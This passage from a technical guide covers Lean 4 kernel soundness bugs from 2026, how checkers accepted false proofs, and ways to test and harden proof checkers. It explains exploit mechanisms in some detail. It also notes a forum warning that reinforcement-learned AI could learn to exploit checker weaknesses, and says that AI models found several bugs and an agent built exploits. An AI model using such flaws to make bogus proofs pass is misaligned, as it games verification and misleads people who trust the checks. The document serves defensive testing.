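| About 21 July | nanoda receives a fix for an unrelated bug that Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the "disproof" |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and opens issue 14576; a fix follows about an hour later, and Lean 4.32.2 includes it |
| 2 August | Jonathan Brossard publishes a security advisory |
| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 adds ten more kernel changes |
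| 21 August | Lean 4.33.1 closes a related gap |

Gopinathan reduced the disproof of an open conjecture, which was suspicious but could in principle have been right, to a shorter proof of False, which had to be wrong.

### Reproducing the result

Reproducing a result on current versions of the checkers can change the outcome. Kumar's proof passed an old version of nanoda, so the two checkers appeared to agree. The latest version would have rejected the proof, and the rejection would probably have shown which declaration was faulty.

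The tester must also confirm that the kernel checked the proof. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a version of the exploit that proves 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 and lists the shortcuts it avoids: `sorry`, the function that adds declarations without checking them, the debugging option that turns the kernel off, code in another language, and an altered `.olean` file. Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms, and replaying the compiled declarations through the kernel gave the same result. Such a list is useful because Lean can display a bogus proof as correct even when the kernel is not at fault, as it did with the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits.

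### The missing check

Lean has no complete written specification, but it clearly requires every argument to have the type that the function or type constructor expects, even if the argument does not affect the result. The official kernel failed to enforce this rule for some nested inductive types.

Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives a harmless example of such a type, a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees:

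```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To process the definition of `Tree`, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, roughly as if the user had defined a special type of tree lists alongside `Tree`. A tree list is either empty or a tree followed by another tree list.

The kernel then checks both definitions. This usually covers everything in the original, because the arguments reappear in the auxiliary type. `Tree`, the argument of `List`, reappears as the type of a tree list's first element. But some types have a parameter that their constructors don't use:

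```
inductive Slot (A : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | empty : Slot A n
  | full  : A → Slot A n

inductive Chain where
  | link : Slot Chain 5 → Chain
```

No constructor of `Slot` has a field that mentions `n`, so `n` is a phantom parameter. The auxiliary type for `Slot Chain 5` has one constructor for an empty slot and one for a slot that holds a `Chain`, and the 5 appears in neither.

This example is valid because 5 is a number, as required. But the old kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it would not have detected an ill-typed argument in place of the 5. The fixed kernel type-checks the argument before discarding it. De Moura classifies the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, so correcting the program was enough.

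### Two unrelated bugs in one proof

nanoda did type-check these arguments. However, the old version had a different fault, in its treatment of projections, which extract a field from a structure. It did not verify that the structure named in a projection was the one the value belonged to. The proof's ill-typed argument contained exactly this kind of mismatch, so nanoda examined the argument and wrongly approved it, while the official kernel never examined it.

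lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. The port faithfully reproduced the missing check.

| Checker | Type-checks phantom arguments | Detects the wrong structure name | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Never gets that far | Accept |
| lean4lean before its fix | No | Never gets that far | Accept |
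| nanoda before its fix | Yes | No | Accept |
| Official kernel since 4.32.2 | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Current nanoda | Yes | Yes | Reject |

A mutation tool for export files could have found nanoda's bug without any logic specific to nested inductive types, because changing the structure named in a projection is one of the simple edits such a tool could make.

Because both checkers accepted the false proof, Brossard concludes that rechecking with an independent program was not enough against this flaw. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the proof needed a different bug in each program. Brossard is right about the version of nanoda that accepted Kumar's proof. But a user with an up-to-date nanoda would have been safe, which supports de Moura's advice to keep both checkers current.

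### Where the advisories went wrong

The security advisories explain the bug somewhat differently. Brossard names the projection as the root cause, while VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists both the projection and the missing check on nested types.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the case from issue 14576, resolves the difference. It describes the projection as "merely the payload" and identifies the unchecked argument as the fault. The fix supports this, because type-checking the argument would not have helped if the kernel had been unable to recognise a mismatched projection.

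The exploit also used a hash collision. A hash is a short number computed from an expression so that a program can compare expressions quickly. A collision occurs when two different expressions have the same hash. Brossard considers the collision part of the root cause, but VulnCheck describes it as only a technique for reaching the flaw, which agrees with the Arena's description.

Brossard and VulnCheck also differ on which versions are affected, which matters more in practice. Brossard lists versions up to 4.31.0 and reports on 2 August that no stable release contains the fix, but Lean's release notes date version 4.32.2, which contains it, to 28 July. VulnCheck correctly lists every version before 4.32.2, as well as the first release candidate of 4.33.0. Someone relying on Brossard's list might have thought that version 4.32.1 was safe.

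### Shrinking an environment

The input that first reveals a bug usually contains far more than is needed to trigger it. An exported development can have thousands of declarations, only a few of which matter. Integrated shrinking reruns a random generator with simpler choices, so it can't reduce a file that no generator produced. In that case, the tester has to reduce the environment directly.

Whole declarations should go first, because removing one can save thousands of lines:

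1. Find the first declaration on which the checkers disagree, and remove everything after it.
2. Remove every declaration that the disputed one does not use, directly or indirectly.
3. Turn the theorems it does use into axioms. An axiom keeps the statement but needs no proof, so any declarations that only the proof used can go too.

The third cut is suitable only for a disagreement about a single declaration. In a proof of False, it would add an axiom, and the contradiction might then come from that axiom instead of the kernel.

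The tester next reduces the subterms of the remaining declarations. The tester can replace a large expression with a smaller one of the same type, or drop unused arguments and constructor fields. Both checkers have to run again after every cut.

Suppose checker A accepts a definition called `bad`, which has a wrong universe level, and checker B rejects it. The definition returns a pair, and the environment also contains `Pair`, `swap` and `main`. Shrinking might go like this:

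| Cut | A | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `main`, which comes after `bad` | Accept | Reject | Keep the cut |
| Remove `swap`, which `bad` does not use | Accept | Reject | Keep the cut |
| Remove `Pair`, which `bad` uses | Reject | Reject | Undo |
| Make `bad` return only the first component | Accept | Reject | Keep the cut |
| Remove `Pair` again | Accept | Reject | Keep the cut |
| Replace the wrong level with a simpler, correct one | Accept | Accept | Undo |

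Removing `Pair` fails at first but works once `bad` no longer needs it, so it pays to retry failed cuts.

Removing a declaration that seems irrelevant can change a kernel's verdict, because kernels store earlier results. Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) describe a bug whose effect depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

Shrinking can also drift from one bug to another. Kumar's proof contained two, and the condition the tester preserves would determine which one remains:

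- If the old official kernel must accept and the current nanoda must reject, the result should show the official kernel's missing check.
- If the old nanoda must accept and the current nanoda must reject, the result might be just a mismatched projection, with no nested type at all.

The Arena's test for bug 14576 has about 1,100 lines, compared with 128 for the test of wrong recursor rules for the natural numbers. It is probably longer partly because it includes the whole route to a proof of False. A small nested type with an obviously ill-typed argument should be enough to test only the missing check.

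### When no proof of False is known

Sometimes a kernel accepts a questionable definition and nobody knows whether that is dangerous. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains a case closely related to bug 14576. If an inductive type has a parameter, its definition must repeat that parameter unchanged wherever it refers to the type itself. In the test, a nested reference uses a fixed value instead.

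The value has the right type, so the fix for bug 14576 does not catch it. Nobody has found a proof of False in this case, and the resulting type is equivalent to one with a single element. The Arena therefore allows either verdict. Of its 36 checkers, 17 accept the file, 17 reject it and two decline.

Lean's developers changed the official kernel anyway, and it has rejected such declarations since version 4.33.1. This was sensible, because one harmless example doesn't show that every variant is harmless. nanoda and lean4lean still accept the test.

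### Comparator and untrusted proofs

The seriousness of a soundness bug depends on who can exploit it. In a forum discussion, Rute (2025) warned that AI trained by reinforcement learning could easily find a weakness in Lean's checking and learn to exploit it repeatedly. He proposed an officially supported tool for checking untrusted proofs. Rob Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify already existed, but neither had official support.

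Lean's developers now recommend comparator for this purpose. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the axioms that a proof may use. The other party supplies a solution file. According to comparator's README, the tool then works as follows:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox that restricts where the process can write, and exports the result in an even stricter one.
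2. It checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It replays the solution's declarations through the kernel.

The comparison in step 2 prevents the solution from, for example, redefining "prime" to make a theorem about primes easy. Code in the solution runs only during compilation, so it cannot access the process in which the kernel later checks the proof. Comparator also avoids loading the solution's `.olean` file into its own memory, because a malformed file could compromise the program that reads it.

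These protections hold only if the user has not compiled the solution before, since that could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox and the kernel must also work correctly, and because of bug 14576, the kernel did not.

Running a metaprogram inside Lean is one way to create the bad declaration, though VulnCheck and Brossard both write that an attacker has to do this. The declaration is preserved on export, and a kernel in another process can then wrongly accept it. The Arena's test confirms this, because it is an export file that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts.

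The two advisories also give the bug severity scores of 6.8 (medium) and 7.1 (high), using different versions of the same security scale. Neither score helps comparator users much, because they need to know whether the bug survives export.

### Grading twelve kernel changes by reach

For version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes and grades most of them by their effect on soundness and on comparator:

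| Change | What the kernel now does | Soundness bug? | Affects comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14577 | Type-checks arguments to phantom parameters | Yes | Yes |
| 14613 | Recognises levels that may simplify to the level of propositions | Yes | Yes |
| 14498 | Rejects free variables in opaque values | Yes | No |
| 14609 | Corrects a fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| 14616 | Rejects names that contain `_nested` | Yes | No |
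| 14607 | Checks for free variables in more places | Possibly | No |
| 14608 | Checks level parameters in recursive definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe` | Not known to be | – |
| 14615 | Simplifies levels further when handling inductive types | No | – |
| 14621 | Checks nested inductive types more strictly | Hardening | – |
| 14631 | Compares structure names when comparing projections | Hardening | – |
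| 14632 | Checks more of its own assumptions | Hardening | – |
| 14633 | Checks the types of local variables sooner | Hardening | – |

The first two bugs in the table are the most serious for anyone who checks proofs from strangers, because neither exporting the proof nor checking it in a separate process stops them. According to Lean's notes, running nanoda as well does stop them.

The second involves universe levels. Propositions live at level 0, and the kernel restricts how a proof can be used because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. A level can equal 0 without being written as 0. For example, `imax 1 0` is 0 by definition. If the kernel does not identify such a level as 0, it may skip a restriction it should apply. An exhaustive test of small levels should therefore use them in inductive types and projections as well as compare them with each other.

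The next four changes matter less to comparator users. According to Lean's notes, some of the bugs need a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process, which was already unsafe. Free variables can't reach comparator because the export format can't represent them. The reason the `_nested` bug doesn't affect comparator is less clear, since an export file can contain names of that form. A tester who finds a similar bug should write the bad declaration to a file and try it on a fresh kernel instead of guessing the bug's grade from its mechanism.

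None of the remaining six changes fixes a known soundness bug. Four harden the kernel by adding checks that would limit the damage if another part of it failed. For example, if a mismatched projection ever got past the type checker again, the comparison of structure names would make the kernel less likely to confuse it with a valid one.

A bug that gets past Comparator can also get past independent checkers. One that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026 also got past nanoda, so a tester should try every confirmed case on the independent checkers too.

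### Reporting, fixing and keeping the test

A useful report contains the shrunken input, each checker's exact version and verdict, and the rule that one of them breaks. It should also state whether a proof of False is known and whether that proof still works after export. If one checker is a port of another, both developers need to hear about the bug.

Brossard points out that Lean had no published security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reports on GitHub. A private channel would have made little difference to bug 14576, because Kumar's proof had been public for three days. For other bugs, it could give the developers time to release a fix before anyone else knows how to exploit the bug. Brossard quotes de Moura's warning that such cases will continue because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

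Breitner reviewed the fix for bug 14576 and suggested improvements before it was merged. After a fix like this, developers should recheck large valid libraries, because an added check that is too strict would create a completeness bug. Brossard advises organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. These proofs are unlikely to depend on the bug by accident, since Lean's front end rejects the ill-typed argument, but rechecking them takes little effort.

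Lean Kernel Arena keeps the bug's test file to catch the same mistake in other checkers. In late November 2026, 31 checkers rejected the file, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Four gave no verdict, and metalean-fast still accepted it. This result doesn't show whether metalean-fast skips the phantom argument or, like the old nanoda, checks it but misses the mismatched projection. A second test with a truth value where the type requires a number would show which.

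## Which bugs these tests miss, and how to measure what they catch

Changing one field in an export file would have exposed the old nanoda's part in bug 14576. The soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed next are much harder to reach with such edits. In August 2026, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three of them, which he had found with the company's internal models. Each led to a proof of False. According to Lean (2026), all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check strangers' proofs but hardly to those who only compile their own code.

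### A mistake in two checkers at once

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose we prove that an even number above 2 exists, once using 4 and once using 6. If a projection could extract the number from each proof, 4 would equal 6 because the proofs are equal. The kernel therefore checks that a projection from a proof returns only another proof, never data such as a number.

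The guard relies on a function called `is_prop`, which checks whether an expression is a proposition. It computed the expression's type, simplified it, and returned true if the result was exactly `Sort 0`, the universe of propositions. For some ill-formed expressions, the simplification got stuck before it reached any universe. The kernel should have rejected these expressions, but `is_prop` returned false, so the kernel skipped the guard and a projection could take data out of a proof. Change 14807 makes the kernel reject them.

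According to Lean's notes on version 4.33.1, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, although Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately and in another language. Comparing the two checkers would therefore not have exposed the proof. Two people can easily make this mistake independently, because a yes-or-no function has no third answer for "this expression makes no sense", and "no" looks like the natural default.

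lean4lean might have exposed it. Lean's developers believe it doesn't have this bug, even though it is largely a port of the official kernel. If they are right, two checkers would have accepted the proof and one would have rejected it, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. A tester should investigate every lone rejection.

After the developers fixed `is_prop`, the kernel's code for inductive types still contained its own copy of the old check, next to a comment that it should use `is_prop`. They corrected the copy in another change, 14843. A regression test for the original fault might not reach a copy elsewhere, so it also helps to search the source for copies.

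### An answer that depended on earlier questions

A kernel often has to compare the same expressions repeatedly, so Lean's kernel stores the results. Until change 14806, it put expressions into groups to do this. Whenever it found that two expressions were equal, it merged their groups and from then on treated everything in the merged group as equal.

This looks harmless, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But the kernel's comparison procedure is incomplete. It can confirm the first two equations and still fail to confirm the third. For three such expressions, `v0`, `v1` and `v2`, the answer depended on what the kernel had compared before:

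| Earlier successful comparisons | Is `v0` equal to `v2`? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| `v0` with `v1` | No |
| `v1` with `v2` | No |
| `v0` with `v1`, and `v1` with `v2` | Yes |

None of the answers in this table is a soundness bug by itself. "Yes" is correct because the equation follows from the other two. "No" means only that the kernel failed to confirm a true equation, as every Lean checker sometimes must. Testing one query at a time therefore can't reveal the fault, even with a perfect oracle. A tester who starts a fresh kernel for each query will see only the first row.

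The danger comes when the kernel runs the same check twice and gets different results. It generates a recursor's type and its computation rules in separate steps, and the two must agree on details such as which arguments come with an induction hypothesis. A crafted input used the inconsistent results to produce a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, which led to a proof of False. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits. Joachim Breitner's new tool lean-inductive-models catches both, as does nanoda.

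A tester can look for order dependence without a second checker:

1. Take 1,000 small expressions of the same type and compare every pair in a fresh kernel, which makes 499,500 comparisons.
2. Search the recorded answers for trios in which two pairs are equal and the kernel can't confirm the third.
3. For each of these trios, compare the two equal pairs and then the third pair, all in one kernel. The last answer should still be "no".

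Step 2 needs no further kernel runs, which saves a great deal of time because 1,000 expressions form about 166 million trios. The Lean Kernel Arena's corner cases already seem to include one suitable trio. For whole export files, the tester could instead reorder declarations that don't depend on each other and check that the verdict stays the same.

The fixed kernel stores each result under the exact pair it compared, so earlier comparisons of other pairs no longer affect the answer.

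### Inputs too large to generate

Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If a program created enough references to one object, the count wrapped around, and the runtime could free the object while the kernel was still using it. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False.

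The 18 GB figure makes sense if the counter reserves one bit for a sign. It would then overflow after 2^31 references, which take up about 17.2 GB at eight bytes each. A random generator would essentially never produce that many references to one object, and most fuzzing campaigns limit each process to far less memory.

Lowering the limit is more practical than enlarging the input. A tester could build Lean with an 8-bit counter, which overflows after at most 256 references, and run the ordinary tests on that build. This could also work for other overflows, such as the truncated field numbers in Lean and the overflow in metamath-exe.

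Change 14838 fixes the counter with a technique from the programming language Koka. When an object's count overflows, the runtime freezes the object and never frees it. This may waste some memory, but an overflow can no longer cause the runtime to free an object the kernel is still using.

nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. lean4lean and con-leche do use it, and con-leche's correctness proof wouldn't rule out a fault like this one. con-ron, the Rust translation of con-leche, is useful for exactly this reason.

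### Code beneath the kernel

Lean's kernel relies on GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, for large whole numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases of Lean used GMP 6.1.2 until August 2026, when Lean's developers switched all official releases to 6.3.0. Anyone building Lean from source now also needs 6.3.0 or later, unless they override the requirement.

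An independent checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error if the tests included numbers that trigger it. The tester can also do without a second checker, because Lean has a build option that replaces GMP with its own large-number code. Running the same calculations on both builds would show any difference. Uniformly random numbers are poor inputs because arithmetic libraries tend to fail at boundaries. Numbers with long runs of zeros and ones, or lengths close to a multiple of 64 bits, are more likely to trigger a missed carry.

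The string-slicing bug that Trail of Bits reported is a mismatch between two versions of one function in Lean. The kernel uses the function's logical definition in proofs, while ordinary programs run separate compiled code. When Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the definition returned the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string.

The kernel never runs this compiled code, so the mismatch alone can't produce a false theorem. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds an axiom stating that the result is right. `#print axioms` lists this axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

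For faults like this, a tester already has two implementations to compare, the logical definition and the compiled code. The test calls both with the same arguments, including empty strings and the largest positions the machine can represent. According to Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, its developers gave floating-point numbers a logical definition and validated it against the native implementation with cases from the existing Berkeley TestFloat suite. Strings and arrays would be good candidates for similar tests.

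### Objects that an export file cannot contain

Lean's kernel assumes that every object in its memory is well formed. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) broke this assumption by using Lean's unsafe features to create a number whose representation in memory no safe program could produce. The kernel's fast arithmetic then produced contradictory results about the number's size, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

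Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof because they load objects from Lean's binary files. But comparator, which first exports the proof as text, rejected it. Exporting turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer type-checked. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours.

Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, argued in the discussion that the problem wasn't specific to numbers. The kernel follows pointers constantly and can't check every one, so he expects similar attacks to work with other malformed objects. He suspects that Rocq's kernel is vulnerable in the same way, since it also follows pointers without checking every one.

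A fuzzer that writes export files will never find such a fault, though one that edits binary files could.

### Wrong rules and misleading statements

If the rules of a logic are inconsistent, every checker that correctly implements them accepts the same proofs of false statements. For example, earlier versions of Isabelle accepted circular definitions that led to a paradox, and later versions reject them. A second checker with the same gap would have accepted the paradox too.

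Testing can still find an inconsistency, but only with an oracle that is independent of the rules, such as truth tables for Isabelle. For a logic as rich as Lean's, the best protection is a consistency proof like con-leche's.

Some faults can mislead readers without involving the kernel's verdict. A reader could easily take the blue check marks beside the false proof from Trail of Bits to mean that the theorem needs no further checking. Lean users can also define their own notation, so a file could display the trivial proposition `True` under the name of a famous conjecture, and every checker would correctly accept the proof.

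A tester can find display faults by printing a theorem's statement, parsing the printed text in a clean copy of the system, and comparing the result with the original. This won't catch a statement that displays correctly but doesn't mean what its author intended. Donaldson recommends carefully reviewing and testing statements and definitions when AI writes the proofs.

### What each kind of fault would take to find

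| Kind of fault | Input needed | Could random generation reach it? | Would a second checker expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake (14807) | A projection that relies on an ill-formed type | Possibly, by mutating types | Not nanoda, but probably lean4lean |
| Order dependence (14806) | Several related comparisons in the right order | Only if it generates sequences | Yes, nanoda does |
| Counter overflow (14838) | Billions of references to one object | No, except in a build with a smaller counter | Yes, if it doesn't use Lean's runtime |
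| Arithmetic library (GMP) | Large numbers that trigger a rare case | Plausibly, if it favours boundary values | Yes, if it doesn't use GMP |
| Compiled code that differs from its definition | An extreme argument | Yes, if it includes extreme values | Unnecessary, because the extra axiom is visible |
| Malformed object in memory | Unsafe code or an edited binary file | Not through export files | Yes, if it reads a text export |
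| Inconsistent rules | Valid declarations that combine into a paradox | Rarely | No, if it follows the same rules |
| Misleading display or statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Only for display, by printing and parsing | No |

A second checker helps most with faults in one program's implementation, such as in its caches, counters or libraries, and least where both programmers had to interpret the same difficult rule.

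### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Some systems compare only two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected them if their outputs differed by too much.

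Supporters also proposed testing two versions by running both on a huge number of inputs and assuming that an output was correct whenever they agreed. Differential testing of proof checkers uses the same idea and depends on the same assumption.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile.

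The experiment worked as follows:

1. The students wrote their programs in Pascal and had instructions not to discuss the project with one another.
2. Each received 15 sets of sample data with the correct outputs, for debugging.
3. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different 200, so that the acceptance tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.
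4. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. The experimenters compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which they had tested much more heavily.

For each input, a program had to produce 241 results, and any discrepancy counted as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23, including those six, were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But their failures coincided far more often than they would by chance, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

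If the 27 programs had failed independently, each on 1% of the inputs (a higher rate than any of them had), a rough calculation gives only about one chance in 5,000 that an experiment with a million inputs would include a case where eight or more failed together. Knight and Leveson formally rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, as quoted by Jack Ganssle, editor of the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*.

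Copying seems an unlikely explanation, given the instructions and the two separate universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and their students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even apparently different mistakes could cause failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases made several parts of the solution difficult. They doubted that minor changes to the working environment would help much.

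The result, though not its specific numbers, applies fairly well to proof checkers. Nested inductive types seem to be one of these difficult areas, since more than half of the wrong acceptances in the Lean Kernel Arena involve tests named after them. The mistake in `is_prop` is another likely example. Bug 14576 resembles what Brilliant and her co-authors described, because two unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same proof.

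Checkers may be even less independent than the students' programs. Their developers can read the official kernel's source, and some have ported parts of it. A checker also only accepts or rejects a proof, so two checkers that wrongly accept the same proof agree even if they have different bugs. Two of the students' programs that failed on the same input could still have disagreed on some of the 241 results.

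On the other hand, the students never compared their programs with one another. Developers of Lean checkers constantly compare theirs and fix the disagreements they find, which removes many faults that only one checker has. The faults they share remain, so mature checkers agree more often, but their agreement isn't necessarily better evidence that they are right.

Language models have renewed interest in the idea because they make extra versions easy to produce. *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post, describes people experimenting with many programs written from one specification. For proof checkers, ten versions from the same model would probably share more mistakes than ten from different people. A Metamath verifier that an AI agent wrote in Go had the same hole as the Python verifier in the agent's working directory. New checkers are still worth having, but a tester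 should find out how each was written before counting it as independent.

### Putting old bugs back

The number of new bugs a test finds is a poor measure of its quality. As Donaldson notes, it depends as much on how reliable the program already is as on how good the test is. Even an excellent fuzzer may find nothing in a kernel that others have already tested hard, while a mediocre one will look impressive on untested code.

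Bug replay avoids this problem. The tester puts fixed bugs back into the kernel one at a time and counts how many the test finds:

1. Take the current kernel and undo the fix for one bug, leaving the other fixes in place.
2. Run the test for a set time, without telling it which bug to look for.
3. Record whether it reports a wrong verdict, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Restore the fix and continue with the next bug.

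Lean's release notes are a good source for a starting set of bugs. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs in the official kernel and the runtime beneath it. The kernel changes listed for version 4.33.0 fix five confirmed soundness bugs, and Selsam reported the other three.

A fuzzer that mutates small export files would probably find at most four of these bugs. According to Lean's notes, the bugs involving free variables (14498), the module system (14609) and `_nested` names (14616) don't affect comparator, which checks exported proofs. Triggering the counter overflow in 14838 takes far too much memory. That leaves 14577, 14613, 14806 and 14807. Knowing this limit before the run makes the score easier to interpret.

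The tester has to restore shared bugs in every checker that had them. When the official kernel had the `is_prop` bug, nanoda had it too. If the tester restores it only in the official kernel, comparison with the current nanoda will expose it at once, and the score will be too high.

Some newer checks can also hide an old bug. For example, undoing the fix for 14806 may no longer lead to a proof of False, because the kernel now checks the recursors it generates. The tester should therefore decide in advance whether to count every wrong intermediate answer or only wrongly accepted declarations.

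With only eight bugs, the score will be imprecise. If a test finds six, its success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Even that range assumes the known bugs are a random sample of all bugs, but they are only the ones somebody managed to find. Designing a generator around these eight bugs will also inflate its score, so it is better to develop the test on some bugs and keep others for the final measurement.

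Testers can enlarge the sample with artificial bugs. They remove one of the kernel's checks, run the test suite, and see whether any test fails. Aaron Hill disabled all the declaration checks in his own checker at once, but removing them one by one would show which ones have no test. This method can't reproduce bugs caused by the absence of a check that nobody thought to write.

### What 64 million clean runs show

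A long test without failures does give a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction `p` of all inputs, and the tester draws `n` inputs at random. The chance that none of them fails is:

```
(1 - p)^n
```

If `p` is larger than about `3/n`, the chance of seeing no failures in `n` tests is below 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about `3/n`. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

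| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 64 million | About 5 in 100 million |

The first row corresponds to Knight and Leveson's acceptance test. Passing it showed only that a program probably failed on less than 1.5% of inputs, so later failures were unsurprising. The last row corresponds to the clean fuzzing campaign that Cai and colleagues reported for Keel, their verified checker for Linux.

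The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. Mutated certificates differ from the ones users submit, so the bound doesn't measure how often Keel will fail in practice. Even for the mutants it is only approximate, because a coverage-guided fuzzer chooses new inputs based on earlier ones instead of drawing them independently. The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect, so a wrong verdict that no oracle recognises counts as a clean run.

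Each Lean run takes 0.4 seconds, so showing even a modest bound, a failure rate below one in a million, takes about two weeks on one processor.

Such a bound has little value against someone deliberately looking for a bug. If a checker gives a wrong verdict for exactly one 64-bit number, a random test of 64 million numbers has about one chance in 290 billion of finding it, and the checker would pass with an excellent bound. But someone who notices the special case in the source code can trigger the bug on the first attempt.

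An attacker needs only one bad input, so how hard it is to find matters more than how rare such inputs are. A language model found all three of Selsam's bugs, even though their failure rates under any ordinary random test would probably be close to zero. The bound is more useful for accidental failures, if the test inputs resemble what users write. For proofs from strangers, knowing that several capable people or models tried and failed to break the code is more informative, although no formula turns this into a probability.

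### Checks that catch the consequences of a bug

Besides fixing the reported bugs, Lean's developers added checks that could stop bugs nobody has found yet. The most interesting one, change 14808, concerns recursors, which the kernel used to generate and add to the environment without checking them again. The kernel now type-checks each recursor's type and checks that each computation rule returns a result of the right type.

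The rule for natural numbers shows what this check can catch. The step function `s` expects both `k` and the result for `k`:

```
correct:  Nat.rec z s (k + 1) = s k (Nat.rec z s k)
faulty:   Nat.rec z s (k + 1) = s k
```

The faulty rule leaves out the result for `k`. Its right-hand side is still well typed, because `s k` is a function that takes one more argument, so checking only that it has some type would miss the error. The new check rejects the rule because it requires the right-hand side to have the type specified for the recursor's result.

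This would have blocked exploits of the order-dependent cache that relied on such a mismatch, even with the cache still faulty. It would also catch a bad recursor with another cause. But it uses the kernel's own type checker, so it could miss a bad recursor if a type checker bug hides the mismatch.

The kernel also limits each number to 128 MB by default. That is more than 300 million decimal digits, which is enough for nearly all proofs. Without a limit, a short expression such as `2 ^ (2 ^ 40)` could make the kernel try to build a number of about 137 GB. The limit also keeps calculations in the range where people have used GMP most. Users who need larger numbers can raise it.

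Since version 4.33.0, Lean also has a setting that controls how deeply the kernel may recurse. The limit used to depend on the machine's stack, so the same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. According to Lean's notes, the error for exceeding it is now the same on every platform, which should remove one source of false alarms when testers compare builds.

If a generated input triggers a failure in one of the kernel's internal checks, the kernel has probably made a mistake earlier, even though it then rejects the declaration. A tester who records only "reject" will miss that mistake. The kernel should therefore report a failed internal check differently from an ordinary type error, and the tester should treat every such report as a possible bug.

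Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, includes all these changes. Reports of further kernel soundness fixes in version 4.35.0 or later are hard to find. It is too early to conclude much from this, because only a few months have passed and the three August bugs became known just weeks after the developers had reviewed and hardened the kernel.
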